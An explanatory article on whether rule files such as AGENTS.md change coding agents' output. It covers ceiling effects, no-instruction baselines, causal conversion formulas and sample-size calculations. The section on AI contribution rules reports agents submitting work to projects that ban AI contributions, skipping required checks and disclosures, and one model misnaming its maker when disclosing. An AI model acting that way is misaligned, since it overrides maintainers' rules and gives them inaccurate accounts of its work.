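# When coding agents already follow the rule: ceiling effects in no-instruction baselines

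## What does it mean to say that a written rule changed what a coding agent did?

A coding agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. When a developer asks it to, say, fix a failing test, the agent searches the repository (the project's folder of code), edits files, runs the tests and revises its work until it stops. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples. Many software projects now keep a text file of standing instructions for agents, such as which commands to run, how to name things and which files to leave alone. It is hard to establish whether these instructions change the code an agent writes, because agents do much of what the instructions require without seeing them.

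### How the text of a rule reaches the model

The program around the model is the harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding agents and define an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model: the tools, the handling of context, the safety controls and the loop that ties them together. It can be tiny. One research system in their sample, Mini-SWE-Agent, manages with roughly 100 lines of Python and a single tool. Anthropic draws the line in the same place for its own product, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. (Benchmark builders use the same word for the program that runs a finished agent against test tasks, which is a different thing.)

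*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together at OpenAI. The harness assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists a directory. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request from a developer can take hundreds of passes through this loop. The main product is usually the changed code on disk, and the closing message mostly confirms the work.

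A rule file is a text file of instructions that the harness gives the agent. The two most common names are CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code uses, and AGENTS.md, an open format that many tools share. The AGENTS.md site describes the format as a README for agents, and its sample file includes lines such as "Single quotes, no semicolons" alongside the commands for installing and testing.

Coding agents load instruction files into the prompt by fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex looks first for a global file in its settings folder, then checks each folder from the top of the repository down to the one where the developer launched it. It takes at most one file per folder and joins the texts in that order, so the most specific instructions come last. It stops adding files once the total reaches a size limit, which is 32 KiB by default. Codex then places the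 joined text in a user message before the developer's request. Claude Code also collects its files from the broadest scope to the narrowest and, according to Anthropic's documentation, delivers them as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the harness's opening instructions. The text then stays in the prompt for the whole loop, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes of such agents generally.

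A written rule is part of the text in the model's prompt. Anthropic calls its rule files "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, regardless of the model's output. A written rule, if it works, does so by shifting what the model produces next. The same prompt also contains the harness's default instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's request and every source file the agent has opened, and any of these may shift the output in the same direction.

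### Satisfying a rule and following it

In an invented example, a Python repository has a rule file with two rules. The first is "use snake_case for function names", which means lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `load_config`. The second is "put the comment `# @tracked` under every `def` line", where `def` is the word that starts a function definition in Python. The agent writes 200 functions across twenty small tasks, and a script checks them. Of these functions, 194 have snake_case names and 194 have the comment, which is 97 percent in both cases.

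Someone on the team might now say that the agent follows both rules. That sentence runs together three claims which need different evidence.

The script can determine from the code alone whether the output satisfies the rule, without any information about the rule file or the model.

For practical purposes, an agent has read a rule if the harness found the file and put its text in the prompt. Developers can check this in Claude Code, where the `/context` command lists the files loaded at launch, and in Codex, whose logs show which files it used. The check is worth making because files can be left out by accident. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it, so one forgotten CLAUDE.md can keep every rule in AGENTS.md out of the prompt.

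Loading a rule does not guarantee that the agent acts on it, either. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions. At the start of most sessions, the harness loaded a real rule, much like the invented comment, that every new or modified function body in a TypeScript project had to begin with `// @tracked`. In those sessions, agents still left the marker out of some functions, and the median first omission came at the fourth function.

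The remaining claim, that the output satisfies the rule *because of the text*, is about what would have happened without the rule, so nobody can verify it from the finished code. A closing message in which the agent reports having followed the project's conventions doesn't verify it either, since the agent could produce that message whether or not the rule had made any difference. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule-following in coding agents, opens with this problem, noting that an agent that looks obedient "may simply have been going to do that anyway". Testing the claim requires running the same tasks without the rule. Because the model samples its output, two runs of one task can differ even under identical conditions, so the comparison has to be between compliance rates over many runs.

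Suppose the team deletes the two rules, changes nothing else and runs the twenty tasks again. Use of snake_case stays at 96 percent, but use of the comment falls to 0 percent.

From here on, output *satisfies* a rule if it matches what the rule requires, for whatever reason, and an agent *follows* a rule if the rule's text is part of the reason for the match. The 97 percent in the example measures how often output satisfied the rule, and for function names the rate was nearly as high before anyone wrote the rule.

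### Measuring the difference

An opportunity is a point in a run at which the rule applies and a checker can judge whether it was kept or broken. For both rules in the example, each new function is one opportunity, so the script has 200. McMillan counts the same way, with a parser that extracts each new or changed function and tests whether its first statement is the marker. Other rules apply far less often. A rule about database changes has no opportunity in a task that never touches the database, and a checker that scored it as "passed" there would credit the agent for following a rule it had no chance to break. Huang and colleagues give each test item 25 to 35 rules but can score only 10 to 27 of them, and they drop the others from the count because the task creates no valid opportunity for them.

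The compliance rate is the share of opportunities in which the output satisfies the rule, whatever the reason. The no-instruction baseline is the compliance rate on the same tasks with the rule left out. Two subtractions follow:

instruction effect = compliance rate with the rule − no-instruction baseline

headroom = 100 percent − no-instruction baseline

Headroom is the largest positive instruction effect that anyone could observe, since no compliance rate goes above 100 percent.

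| Rule (invented figures) | With the rule | No-instruction baseline | Instruction effect | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake_case function names | 97% | 96% | 1 point | 4 points |
| `# @tracked` under every `def` line | 97% | 0% | 97 points | 100 points |

The two effects differ only because their baselines differ. For function names, the measured effect is two functions in 200, a gap that chance could easily produce. More runs would narrow the uncertainty, but the effect cannot exceed 4 points, however strongly the text acts on the model. This loss of measurable difference when the baseline is already near the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect.

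The instruction effect measures what the text adds to existing behaviour, so we can learn very little from it about obedience when that behaviour already satisfies the rule. In this repository, an agent that obeyed every line of the file and an agent that ignored naming rules would have almost the same figures, because both would write snake_case nearly all the time. The 1 point is therefore not good evidence that the agent disregards the naming rule. Headroom limits only the gains, so a badly worded rule could still lower snake_case compliance by as much as 96 points.

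A baseline of zero permits a much stronger inference. If no function has the comment when the rule is absent, a reviewer can attribute practically every one of the 194 comments to the rule. But among the 194 snake_case names, the net gain is two, and the reviewer can't tell which two. McMillan's real marker had a baseline of zero, appearing in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without a rule file.

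If CLAUDE.md were forgotten and neither rule reached the prompt, the comments would disappear and somebody would notice within a day. But compliance with the function-name rule would fall only from 97 to 96 percent, so the team could believe for months that the agent was reading the file.

### Aligned, arbitrary and counter-conventional rules

An agent's default behaviour is what it does without the rule. Part of this comes from the model prior, the model's tendency from training to do something one way before it reads any rule about it. The rest comes from the harness and the repository. How much a test can show about a rule depends first on how closely the rule matches this default.

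An *aligned rule* asks for what the agent already does by default. "Use snake_case for function names" is aligned in an ordinary Python project, where snake_case is already the convention.

An *arbitrary rule* requires something that no convention suggests or forbids, so agents almost never do it unprompted. The rule requiring a `# @tracked` comment is an example. The comment does nothing in the program, and a model has no reason to write it without an instruction in the prompt.

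A *counter-conventional rule* requires the opposite of what agents do by default. In Python, an example is "Use camelCase for function names", which would turn `load_config` into `loadConfig`. This rule has nearly as much headroom as the comment rule, but the agent has to give up a habit to follow it, while the comment rule only requires adding something. A researcher can also run the camelCase rule and the opposite snake_case rule on the same tasks as a *mirrored pair*. Comparing the two results separates the agent's default preference for one style from the effect of the written rule.

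Which of these labels fits a rule depends on the repository as well as the rule's wording. The camelCase rule is aligned in JavaScript, where that style is the norm, and it may be aligned in a Python repository whose functions already have camelCase names. "Single quotes, no semicolons" probably changes little in a codebase already written that way, but a lot in one full of semicolons. Only a run without the rule shows a team which label applies. Huang and colleagues sort the 642 rules in their library into similar but not identical categories, with 18 percent aligned with the default, 44 percent against it and 38 percent neutral.

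### Who needs to know

Rule files are now common. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3 percent of them, and of 59.6 percent of the 89 with the most stars (the site's measure of popularity). He estimates that 98.2 percent of these instruction sets contain at least one rule and that 74.4 percent contain a rule about code conventions or quality, where aligned rules are most likely. The second estimate is less certain, because a language model assigned the subjects and a human reviewer agreed with such assignments only about half the time. The files are also gaining new uses. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes how OpenAI's automated code review now applies the rules in AGENTS.md when it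 looks for faults.

A team that maintains such a file repeatedly judges whether its rules change what the agent does. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends asking of each line, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?", and cutting the line if the answer is no. This is an informal version of the baseline comparison, and most people answer it from memory and a hunch. McMillan notes that the file doesn't confirm whether the agent has followed its rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. With an aligned rule, the team may make the opposite error and credit the file for something the agent was already doing. This error seems especially likely when an agent drafts the file. Claude Code's `/init` command inspects the codebase and writes down the conventions it finds, which the agent could presumably have picked up from the code anyway. Anthropic tells users to then add instructions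 that Claude would not find on its own.

The evidence is mixed on how much harm an unnecessary line in a rule file does. Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan varied file length from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable difference in compliance with his marker. The greater harm is probably misplaced trust. A team that sees 97 percent compliance on function names may conclude that its rule file is what makes the agent comply, and then rely on the same file to stop the agent from logging customer data, where its default behavior could be quite different.

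Benchmarks such as *Harness-IF* rank models by the share of rules their output satisfies. The 12 models in *Harness-IF* score between 72.1 and 85.9 percent. Such scores count a satisfied rule in full whether or not the written rule affected the output, so they all include some compliance that would have happened anyway. Researchers and buyers who compare models can therefore overestimate how well a model follows instructions when its default behavior happens to suit the benchmark's rules.

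## Why do agents follow rules they were never given?

The agent in the invented example wrote 96 percent of its function names in snake_case with no rule in the prompt. Real agents behave similarly because a rule file is rarely the only source of a convention. The model may have learned the convention from code in its training data, or from later training that rewarded tidy, tested work. The harness's default prompt may require it. The source files the agent opens may follow it, and a linter setting, a test or a contributor guide may repeat it. Only the two kinds of training belong to the model prior; the other sources would change if a developer moved the model to another harness or repository. Any of these sources can raise the no-instruction baseline, and the baseline alone doesn't show which ones did.

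### Habits from training

Language models learn to write code largely by predicting existing code, where programmers repeat the same small choices. Python code nearly always has four-space indentation, so a model that continues a Python file in the most likely way will indent by four spaces. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of rule files in open-source projects, quotes a real file with the line "follow PEP 8; 4-space indentation". PEP 8, the standard Python style guide, already prescribes four spaces. The study takes the match between such files and later commits as a sign that agents follow the rules, but the commits would probably match this line even if nobody had written it.

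In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured defaults more directly. They built a small task-management service in Flask, a Python framework for web applications, and removed all six of its endpoints (functions that each answer one kind of web request). Four agents, two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI, then had to add a new endpoint. The task left six choices open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and the hidden tests accepted either option. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents made the same choice as one another.

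The behaviour is about as uniform as it could be, but that doesn't prove that frequency in the training data is the cause. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is also the most direct way to write the code, with no extra conversion or wrapper. The repository also still contained some hints. Its data model stored IDs as integers, and the agents returned them as stored.

Choices of tools can be just as fixed. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Code with the model Claude Fable 5 worked in new projects on prompts that named no tool. It picked GitHub Actions all 55 times it chose a service for building and testing changes, and Stripe all 21 times it chose one for payments. In those projects, a rule requiring Stripe would have had no headroom at all. (Amplifying sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.)

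Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In a system card addendum, OpenAI (2025) describes training codex-1, an early model behind Codex, this way. It trained the model on real coding tasks to match human style and reviewers' preferences for proposed changes, and to keep running tests until they pass. After such training, "run the tests before you finish" may well be an aligned rule.

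A vendor's account of its training is still a poor substitute for a measured baseline. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested a later OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in repositories that require contributors to run certain checks. Without help, the model performed at least one of these checks in 1 of 25 runs.

### What the harness and the existing code add

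*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a research prototype called Ark, recommends that the harness's default prompt cover when the model should read files, run tests and finish. If a harness's prompt already tells the model to test every change, the model still receives that instruction after a team deletes the same line from AGENTS.md. Other harnesses leave more to the model. Ark's first prompt, for example, had 13 lines, which listed the tools and told the model to follow a standard pattern for using them.

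A harness can satisfy a rule without the model's involvement. Some harnesses add a standard line naming the agent to each commit message, which may be all that a rule on disclosing AI assistance requires. Yang and colleagues flag these lines as factory behaviour for that reason.

It is hard to say how much of a typical baseline comes from the harness. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran one model in two harnesses. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) gave both products the same prompts and found that they shared a favourite tool in only 7 of 12 categories, but the products differed in model as well as harness.

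The evidence on existing code is much better. Zhu and colleagues restored the six endpoints, rewrote them all to use the option agents had avoided, and asked for the same new endpoint. The agents then chose that option in 359 of 360 runs. The table shows the no-instruction baseline for each option, treated as a rule a team might write, in the two versions of the repository.

| Possible rule | Runs that satisfy it with no existing endpoints | Runs that satisfy it when all six endpoints do |
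|---|---|---|
| Return IDs as text | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Use camelCase for response fields | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Wrap each response in a `data` field | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Start true/false names with `is_` | 0 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Raise errors for a central handler | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Use an if/elif chain for priority labels | 1 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

These rules all go from full or nearly full headroom to practically none, with no change to the model or the wording. However, the task description in the second version told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any, so the figures combine imitation with obedience to a very general instruction.

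Agents behaved similarly in real repositories without any guidance on the choice. Zhu and colleagues rewrote parts of four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript, and agents copied the nearby style of error handling in all 945 cases that passed the tests and could be classified. They matched the nearby code's use of the `data` wrapper in 355 of 417 cases, or 85 percent. The exceptions were clustered; for example, in one Go project whose nearby handlers all had the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it out in all 30 runs.

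Which files contain a convention strongly affects whether agents follow it. The new endpoint dealt with tasks, and the six existing ones dealt with either tasks or projects. Agents adopted the less usual option in 347 of 360 runs when only the three task files used it, compared with 13 of 360 when only the three project files did. The rate was 21 percent when one task file used the option and 49 percent when two did. The baseline for a half-established convention can therefore be almost anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and it can differ considerably between two tasks in the same repository.

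### Linters, tests and documentation

A linter is a program that checks source code against style rules. An agent may open the linter's settings file, and the linter's error messages enter the prompt whenever the agent runs it. An agent that first writes `loadConfig` may end with `load_config` because the linter rejected the first version. A formatter rewrites the file itself, so the finished code can satisfy a rule about quotation marks whatever the model wrote. A test that expects IDs as text works much like a linter error, since the agent has to change the code to make the test pass. Published figures on how much these tools raise baseline compliance are hard to find.

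There is at least one experiment on documentation. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether rule files, which they call context files, help agents solve programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in popular Python repositories, and 138 from a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, drawn from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files. Four agents tried each task once with no context file and once with a file generated by the agent's recommended setup command. On CTXBENCH, they also tried each task with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed.

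The files made little difference to success rates, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Generated files lowered the rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37), while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on one benchmark and 23 percent on the other.

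Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated context files mostly repeat what the repository's documentation already contains. To check, they generated the files, then deleted the documentation (other files ending in `.md`, example code and everything in the `docs` folder) and ran the tasks again, leaving out Claude Code because of the cost. With no other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average and also did better than the developers' files.

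Comparing that gain of 2.7 points with the earlier loss of 2 points on CTXBENCH would exaggerate the effect of deleting the documentation, because the earlier loss came mostly from Claude Code, whose success rate fell from 73.2 to 65.2 percent with a generated file. For the three agents in both experiments, the published rates imply that a generated file raised success by an average of about 0.2 points when the documentation was in place. Deleting the documentation therefore increased the file's benefit by roughly 2.5 points. This is consistent with the idea that the documentation had already given agents the help the file would provide, but the evidence is weak because each agent's success rate on CTXBENCH has a standard error of about 4 points, and Gloaguen and colleagues give no p-value for the 2.7-point gain.

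An agent can also follow an instruction without solving more tasks, and Gloaguen and colleagues found signs of this. Agents ran uv, a package manager for Python, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may come from the repositories, since developers who mention uv have presumably set their projects up for it. Still, the gap suggests that a line in the file can greatly change what an agent does when its default is to do something else. Gloaguen and colleagues add that all their tasks were in Python, which is so common in training data that models may already have learned much of what a context file contains.

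### Four rules about AI contributions

Yang and colleagues found that default compliance can vary widely from one rule to another, and that a low baseline doesn't guarantee that giving agents the rule will have an effect. Open-source projects have received large numbers of AI-generated contributions, and many have responded with written rules. Yang and colleagues collected 106 issues from 49 repositories with such rules and sorted the rules into four types. *Disclose* rules require a contributor to state that AI helped. *Verify* rules require certain checks before submission. *Refuse* rules ban AI-generated contributions, so an agent complies only by declining and giving the ban as its reason. *Hand off* rules require a human to take a certain step, such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal to merge a change).

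They tested four harness-model pairs, each in four conditions. In the unaided condition, the agent received the repository as any contributor's agent would. In the reminder condition, they added one sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to comply with the repository's AI contribution policy, without stating the policy. In the quote condition, they copied the rule itself into AGENTS.md. In the feedback condition, they took an unaided run that had broken the rule and sent the agent a single message that named the clause and asked it to fix its submission. A script checked what it could from each run's record, and a language model judged the rest after calibration against labels from two of the researchers.

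| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quote | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | After feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quote | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
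| | After feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quote | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | After feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder or quote | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| | After feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The feedback rates include runs that had already complied unaided.

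The unaided condition is close to a no-instruction baseline, but the rule was still somewhere in the repository. In 19 of the 106 issues, the harness loaded it automatically. In the others, the agents opened the file with the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5 percent). Most of the unaided compliance must therefore be default behaviour. That compliance was substantial for disclosure, and for verification in three of the four agents.

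The best comparison in the table for seeing what a written rule adds is between the quote and the unaided condition. For disclosure, the quote raised compliance by 43 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 36 for GPT-5.5 and 40 for Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed roughly where it was. For verification, the quote barely raised any model's compliance. GPT-5.5 started at 92 percent, so we can learn very little from its lack of improvement, as with the invented snake_case rule. But a ceiling can't explain the result for GPT-5.3-Codex, which only went from 4 to 8 percent.

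After feedback, by contrast, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in all 27 cases where it received the message, so it evidently could run them. But a message that names a violation after it happens is a much stronger intervention than a line in a rule file, and its success is not evidence that the line would work. Feedback helped GPT-5.3-Codex less with disclosure, partly because it sometimes named the wrong company as its maker, and Yang and colleagues count a false disclosure as a violation.

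None of the four agents refused in the no-instruction baseline, and quoting the ban changed almost nothing. With the quote, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the others in none. When feedback told the agents that the project banned AI contributions and asked them to withdraw, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. The abstract's claim that agents never refused under any condition is therefore slightly too strong. The paper's statement that handoff was zero in every condition is also slightly too strong, because the table has no handoff estimate for the reminder or the quote, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered in 3 of 9 cases after feedback.

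So a large positive effect can show only when the baseline is low, but a low baseline doesn't guarantee one. McMillan's marker comment also had a baseline of zero, yet agents wrote it once a loaded rule required it. The results may differ because the baselines were low for different reasons. An extra comment doesn't conflict with an agent's training or task, whereas refusing means abandoning the fix the user asked for. Yang and colleagues suggest that coding agents are never rewarded in training for stopping, which is plausible but untested in their study. A model may also notice the rule but give the user's request priority over text in the repository, which would explain the zero.

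All of these rates come from small samples. Most cells have 25 to 30 valid runs, and handoff has only 9 or 10 per agent. Yang and colleagues calculate that 0 of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6 percent, and 0 of 9 with one as high as 33.6 percent. Shifts of one or two runs are within the noise, including the verification result for GPT-5.3-Codex and most of the changes in refusal. They published these figures before doing their pre-registered repeated runs.

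### Baselines change with the model

In the same harness and on the same issues, GPT-5.3-Codex had an unaided verification rate of 4 percent, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.5. A rule requiring verification could therefore raise the rate by at most 96 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8 for GPT-5.5.

Amplifying tracked this kind of change by giving Claude Code the same prompts in the same new projects with five Claude models. When the task was to add caching (storing results for reuse), Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and relied on existing tools such as Redis. The share of custom caches rose to 27 percent with Opus 4.5, 33 with Opus 4.6, 46 with Opus 4.8 and 57 with Fable 5. The headroom for a rule such as "write your own cache" would therefore have shrunk from 100 to 43 points. The Fable 5 figure rests on only 28 choices, and some of the runs were months apart, so updates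 to the harness may have contributed to the rise.

Defaults don't all drift in the same direction, and some don't drift at all. For feature flags, which turn parts of a program on and off, the share of custom code was 66 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and 71 percent with Fable 5, with no steady trend in between. The four agents that Zhu and colleagues tested came from two companies but shared the same six defaults. Simple choices with one obviously direct answer may be more stable than choices of tools or habits of work, but two small sets of tasks are limited evidence for a general pattern.

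A model name doesn't always identify one fixed version, either. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said developers should expect updates to the model snapshot behind GPT-5-Codex. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of several Claude models, reports that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Ordinary variation between samples could explain a single failure just as well, and only repeated runs on both days would have distinguished the two explanations.

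A baseline therefore measures one model version in one harness and one repository, and a team that reuses an old one can badly misjudge a rule's effect. Suppose a team measured verification at 4 percent on GPT-5.3-Codex without the rule, then upgraded to GPT-5.5, added the rule and measured 92 percent. It would credit the rule with an 88-point gain, even though GPT-5.5 reached 92 percent without the rule in Yang and colleagues' figures.

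## What does a high baseline do to the measured effect?

A high baseline limits how much a rule can improve the result, and a small improvement takes many runs to measure. In Yang and colleagues' test, a verification rule could improve GPT-5.5's result by at most 8 points.

### The bound

Write p₀ for the no-instruction baseline and p₁ for the compliance rate with the rule, both as fractions. The limit that headroom sets on the instruction effect is then

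p₁ − p₀ ≤ 1 − p₀

whatever the agent does with the text.

A team can estimate an upper bound on a rule's benefit before testing the rule. Suppose the agent follows the rule in 95 of 100 independent runs without seeing it. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the true baseline is 88.8 to 97.8 percent, so no wording of the rule is likely to raise compliance by more than about 11 percentage points on those tasks.

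### A model of conversion

Most rules will fall short of the bound. To say by how much, we need some model of what the rule does. The simplest one starts from the cases in which the agent would break the rule if left alone, which make up a share 1 − p₀ of the total. Suppose the rule converts a fraction f of these into compliance and leaves all other cases as they were. Then

p₁ = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × f

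and the instruction effect is (1 − p₀) × f.

A rule with f = 0.68 corrects about two in three violations. If the baseline is zero, adding the rule raises compliance by 68 points. If the baseline is 95 percent, only 5 percent of cases are left to correct, so the same rule raises compliance by just 0.05 × 0.68, or 3.4 points, even though it corrects the same share of violations.

Solving for f gives

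f = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

which is the share of the headroom that the rule closes. The fraction is about a century old. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, needed it because some insects die without any spray, so the raw death rate gives the spray credit for deaths it didn't cause. A team that credits its rule file for snake_case makes the same mistake. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the idea from Abbott through medical statistics, where Sheps proposed it in 1958, to Cheng's 1997 theory of how people judge causes, and notes that researchers keep rediscovering it.

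Tian and Pearl (2013) give the fraction f an exact causal meaning in *Probabilities of Causation*. Their "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that a case with neither the cause nor the outcome would have had the outcome if the cause had been present. For a rule file, it is the chance that a run that broke the rule without the text would have followed it with the text. This probability equals f if nothing about a run influences whether it gets the rule, which a researcher can ensure by assigning the rule at random, and if the rule never turns compliance into a violation. The second condition is called monotonicity.

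Monotonicity is harder to guarantee. An ambiguous rule could lead an agent to a wrong reading where its habit was right. If the rule spoils a share h of the cases that would have complied, the model becomes

p₁ = p₀ × (1 − h) + (1 − p₀) × f

At a baseline of 95 percent, compliant cases far outnumber violations, so a rule that spoils even a small share of them can cancel its own gain. If the rule corrects 68 percent of violations (f = 0.68) and spoils 3.6 percent of compliant cases (h = 0.036), the researcher sees no effect, even though the rule changes the outcome in almost 7 percent of all cases.

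Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl show that f is only the lower end of a range for the probability of sufficiency, or zero if the rule lowers compliance overall. A rise in compliance from 95 to 98 percent is compatible with a probability anywhere from 60 to 100 percent, and no change from 95 percent is compatible with anything from 0 to 100. At a baseline of zero, the range shrinks to the single value p₁ because there is no compliance for the rule to reduce. Assuming monotonicity therefore makes no difference for the `# @tracked` comment, but any estimate of f for the snake_case rule depends heavily on it.

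A further complication is that models sample their output. If an agent complies 95 percent of the time and the rule does nothing, 95 percent of the runs that broke the rule would comply on a second try anyway. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) shows that for random processes like this, the classical formula again gives only the lower end of a range when the only condition is that the treatment never lowers the probability of the outcome. So f is best read as the net share of violations that disappear. It doesn't identify which runs complied because of the rule.

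Using the same value of f at two baselines is an even stronger assumption. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) works out when it is justified in medicine. Besides monotonicity, it requires that whatever determines whether the treatment works on a patient is unrelated to that patient's risk without it. This could easily fail for coding agents. The few violations left at a 95 percent baseline may be the hardest to prevent, for example in folders where all the nearby code breaks the convention, and then f would be smaller there than for an arbitrary rule. The examples hold f at 0.68 to show how the baseline changes the measured effect of a rule of fixed strength, but whether real rules have a fixed strength is an empirical question.

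### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that a real effect of the stated size has an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result, while a rule with no effect has a 5 percent chance of doing so. For two independent groups of equal size, a standard formula for the number of runs per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

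where p̄ is the average of p₀ and p₁.

For 95 against 99 percent, the formula gives 285 runs with the rule and 285 without it. For 0 against 68 percent, it gives 7 in each group. The formula is too rough for groups that small, but Fisher's exact test, which needs no approximation, has 77 percent power with 8 runs per group and 87 percent with 9.

The next table keeps f at 0.68 and changes only the baseline. The first row uses the exact test and the rest use the formula.

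| Baseline | With the rule | Effect in points | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 68 | 9 |
| 50% | 84% | 34 | 29 |
| 80% | 93.6% | 13.6 | 97 |
| 90% | 96.8% | 6.8 | 209 |
| 95% | 98.4% | 3.4 | 433 |
| 99% | 99.68% | 0.68 | 2,225 |

Each halving of the headroom roughly doubles the number of runs needed to detect the effect. Rates close to 100 percent vary less from sample to sample, but this only partly offsets the smaller effect. The number of runs is proportional to the variance divided by the squared effect. As the headroom shrinks, the variance falls roughly in proportion to it, while the squared effect falls with the square of the headroom.

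When baseline compliance is high, even a perfect rule's effect is hard to detect. If 95 of 100 runs comply without the rule and all 100 comply with it, the rule has removed every violation, yet Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06. Detecting the effect of the invented snake_case rule, which moved compliance from 96 to 97 percent, would take about 5,300 independent observations per group.

Functions written in one session tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 independent runs. Running the same tasks in both groups and analysing the differences task by task can recover some precision, particularly when a few tasks cause most of the violations. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the formulas for both designs.

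They also warn about the error bars that most evaluations of language models use, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. The estimated standard error shrinks to zero as the rate approaches 0 or 100 percent, so an agent that complies in 20 of 20 runs gets an interval from 100 to 100 percent. Wilson's interval for the same data goes down to 84 percent. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 observations, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, averaged over true rates from 0 to 100 percent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, for pass/fail data, Wilson's intervals contained the true value 95.3 percent of the time overall and 90.8 percent in the worst setting. Intervals from a basic bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the data, contained it 82.5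 percent of the time overall and 16.6 percent in the worst setting.

### Dividing by a small headroom

When most runs already comply without a rule, the rule has little room to raise compliance, so it seems fair to report f, the fraction of that headroom it gains. Suppose 95 of 100 runs comply without the rule and 96 of 100 comply with it. Then f = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, which sounds like a modest but real effect, although the difference is only one run.

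The standard error of that 0.2 is about 0.52. Since f equals 1 minus the ratio of the two violation rates, here 1 − 4/5, the estimate depends entirely on four violations with the rule and five in the baseline runs. Three baseline violations would have made f −0.33, and eight would have made it 0.5. Chance could easily produce either count. A 95 percent interval for f, calculated on the ratio, runs from −1.9 to 0.78, so the rule might remove three quarters of the violations or nearly triple them.

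With a baseline of zero and 20 compliant runs out of 100, f is also 0.2, but its standard error is 0.04, so the same number of runs (200) gives an estimate 13 times as precise.

(A quicker calculation that treats the headroom as a known constant gives a standard error of 0.59 in the first case. It is slightly too large, because an unlucky baseline shifts the top and the bottom of the fraction together.)

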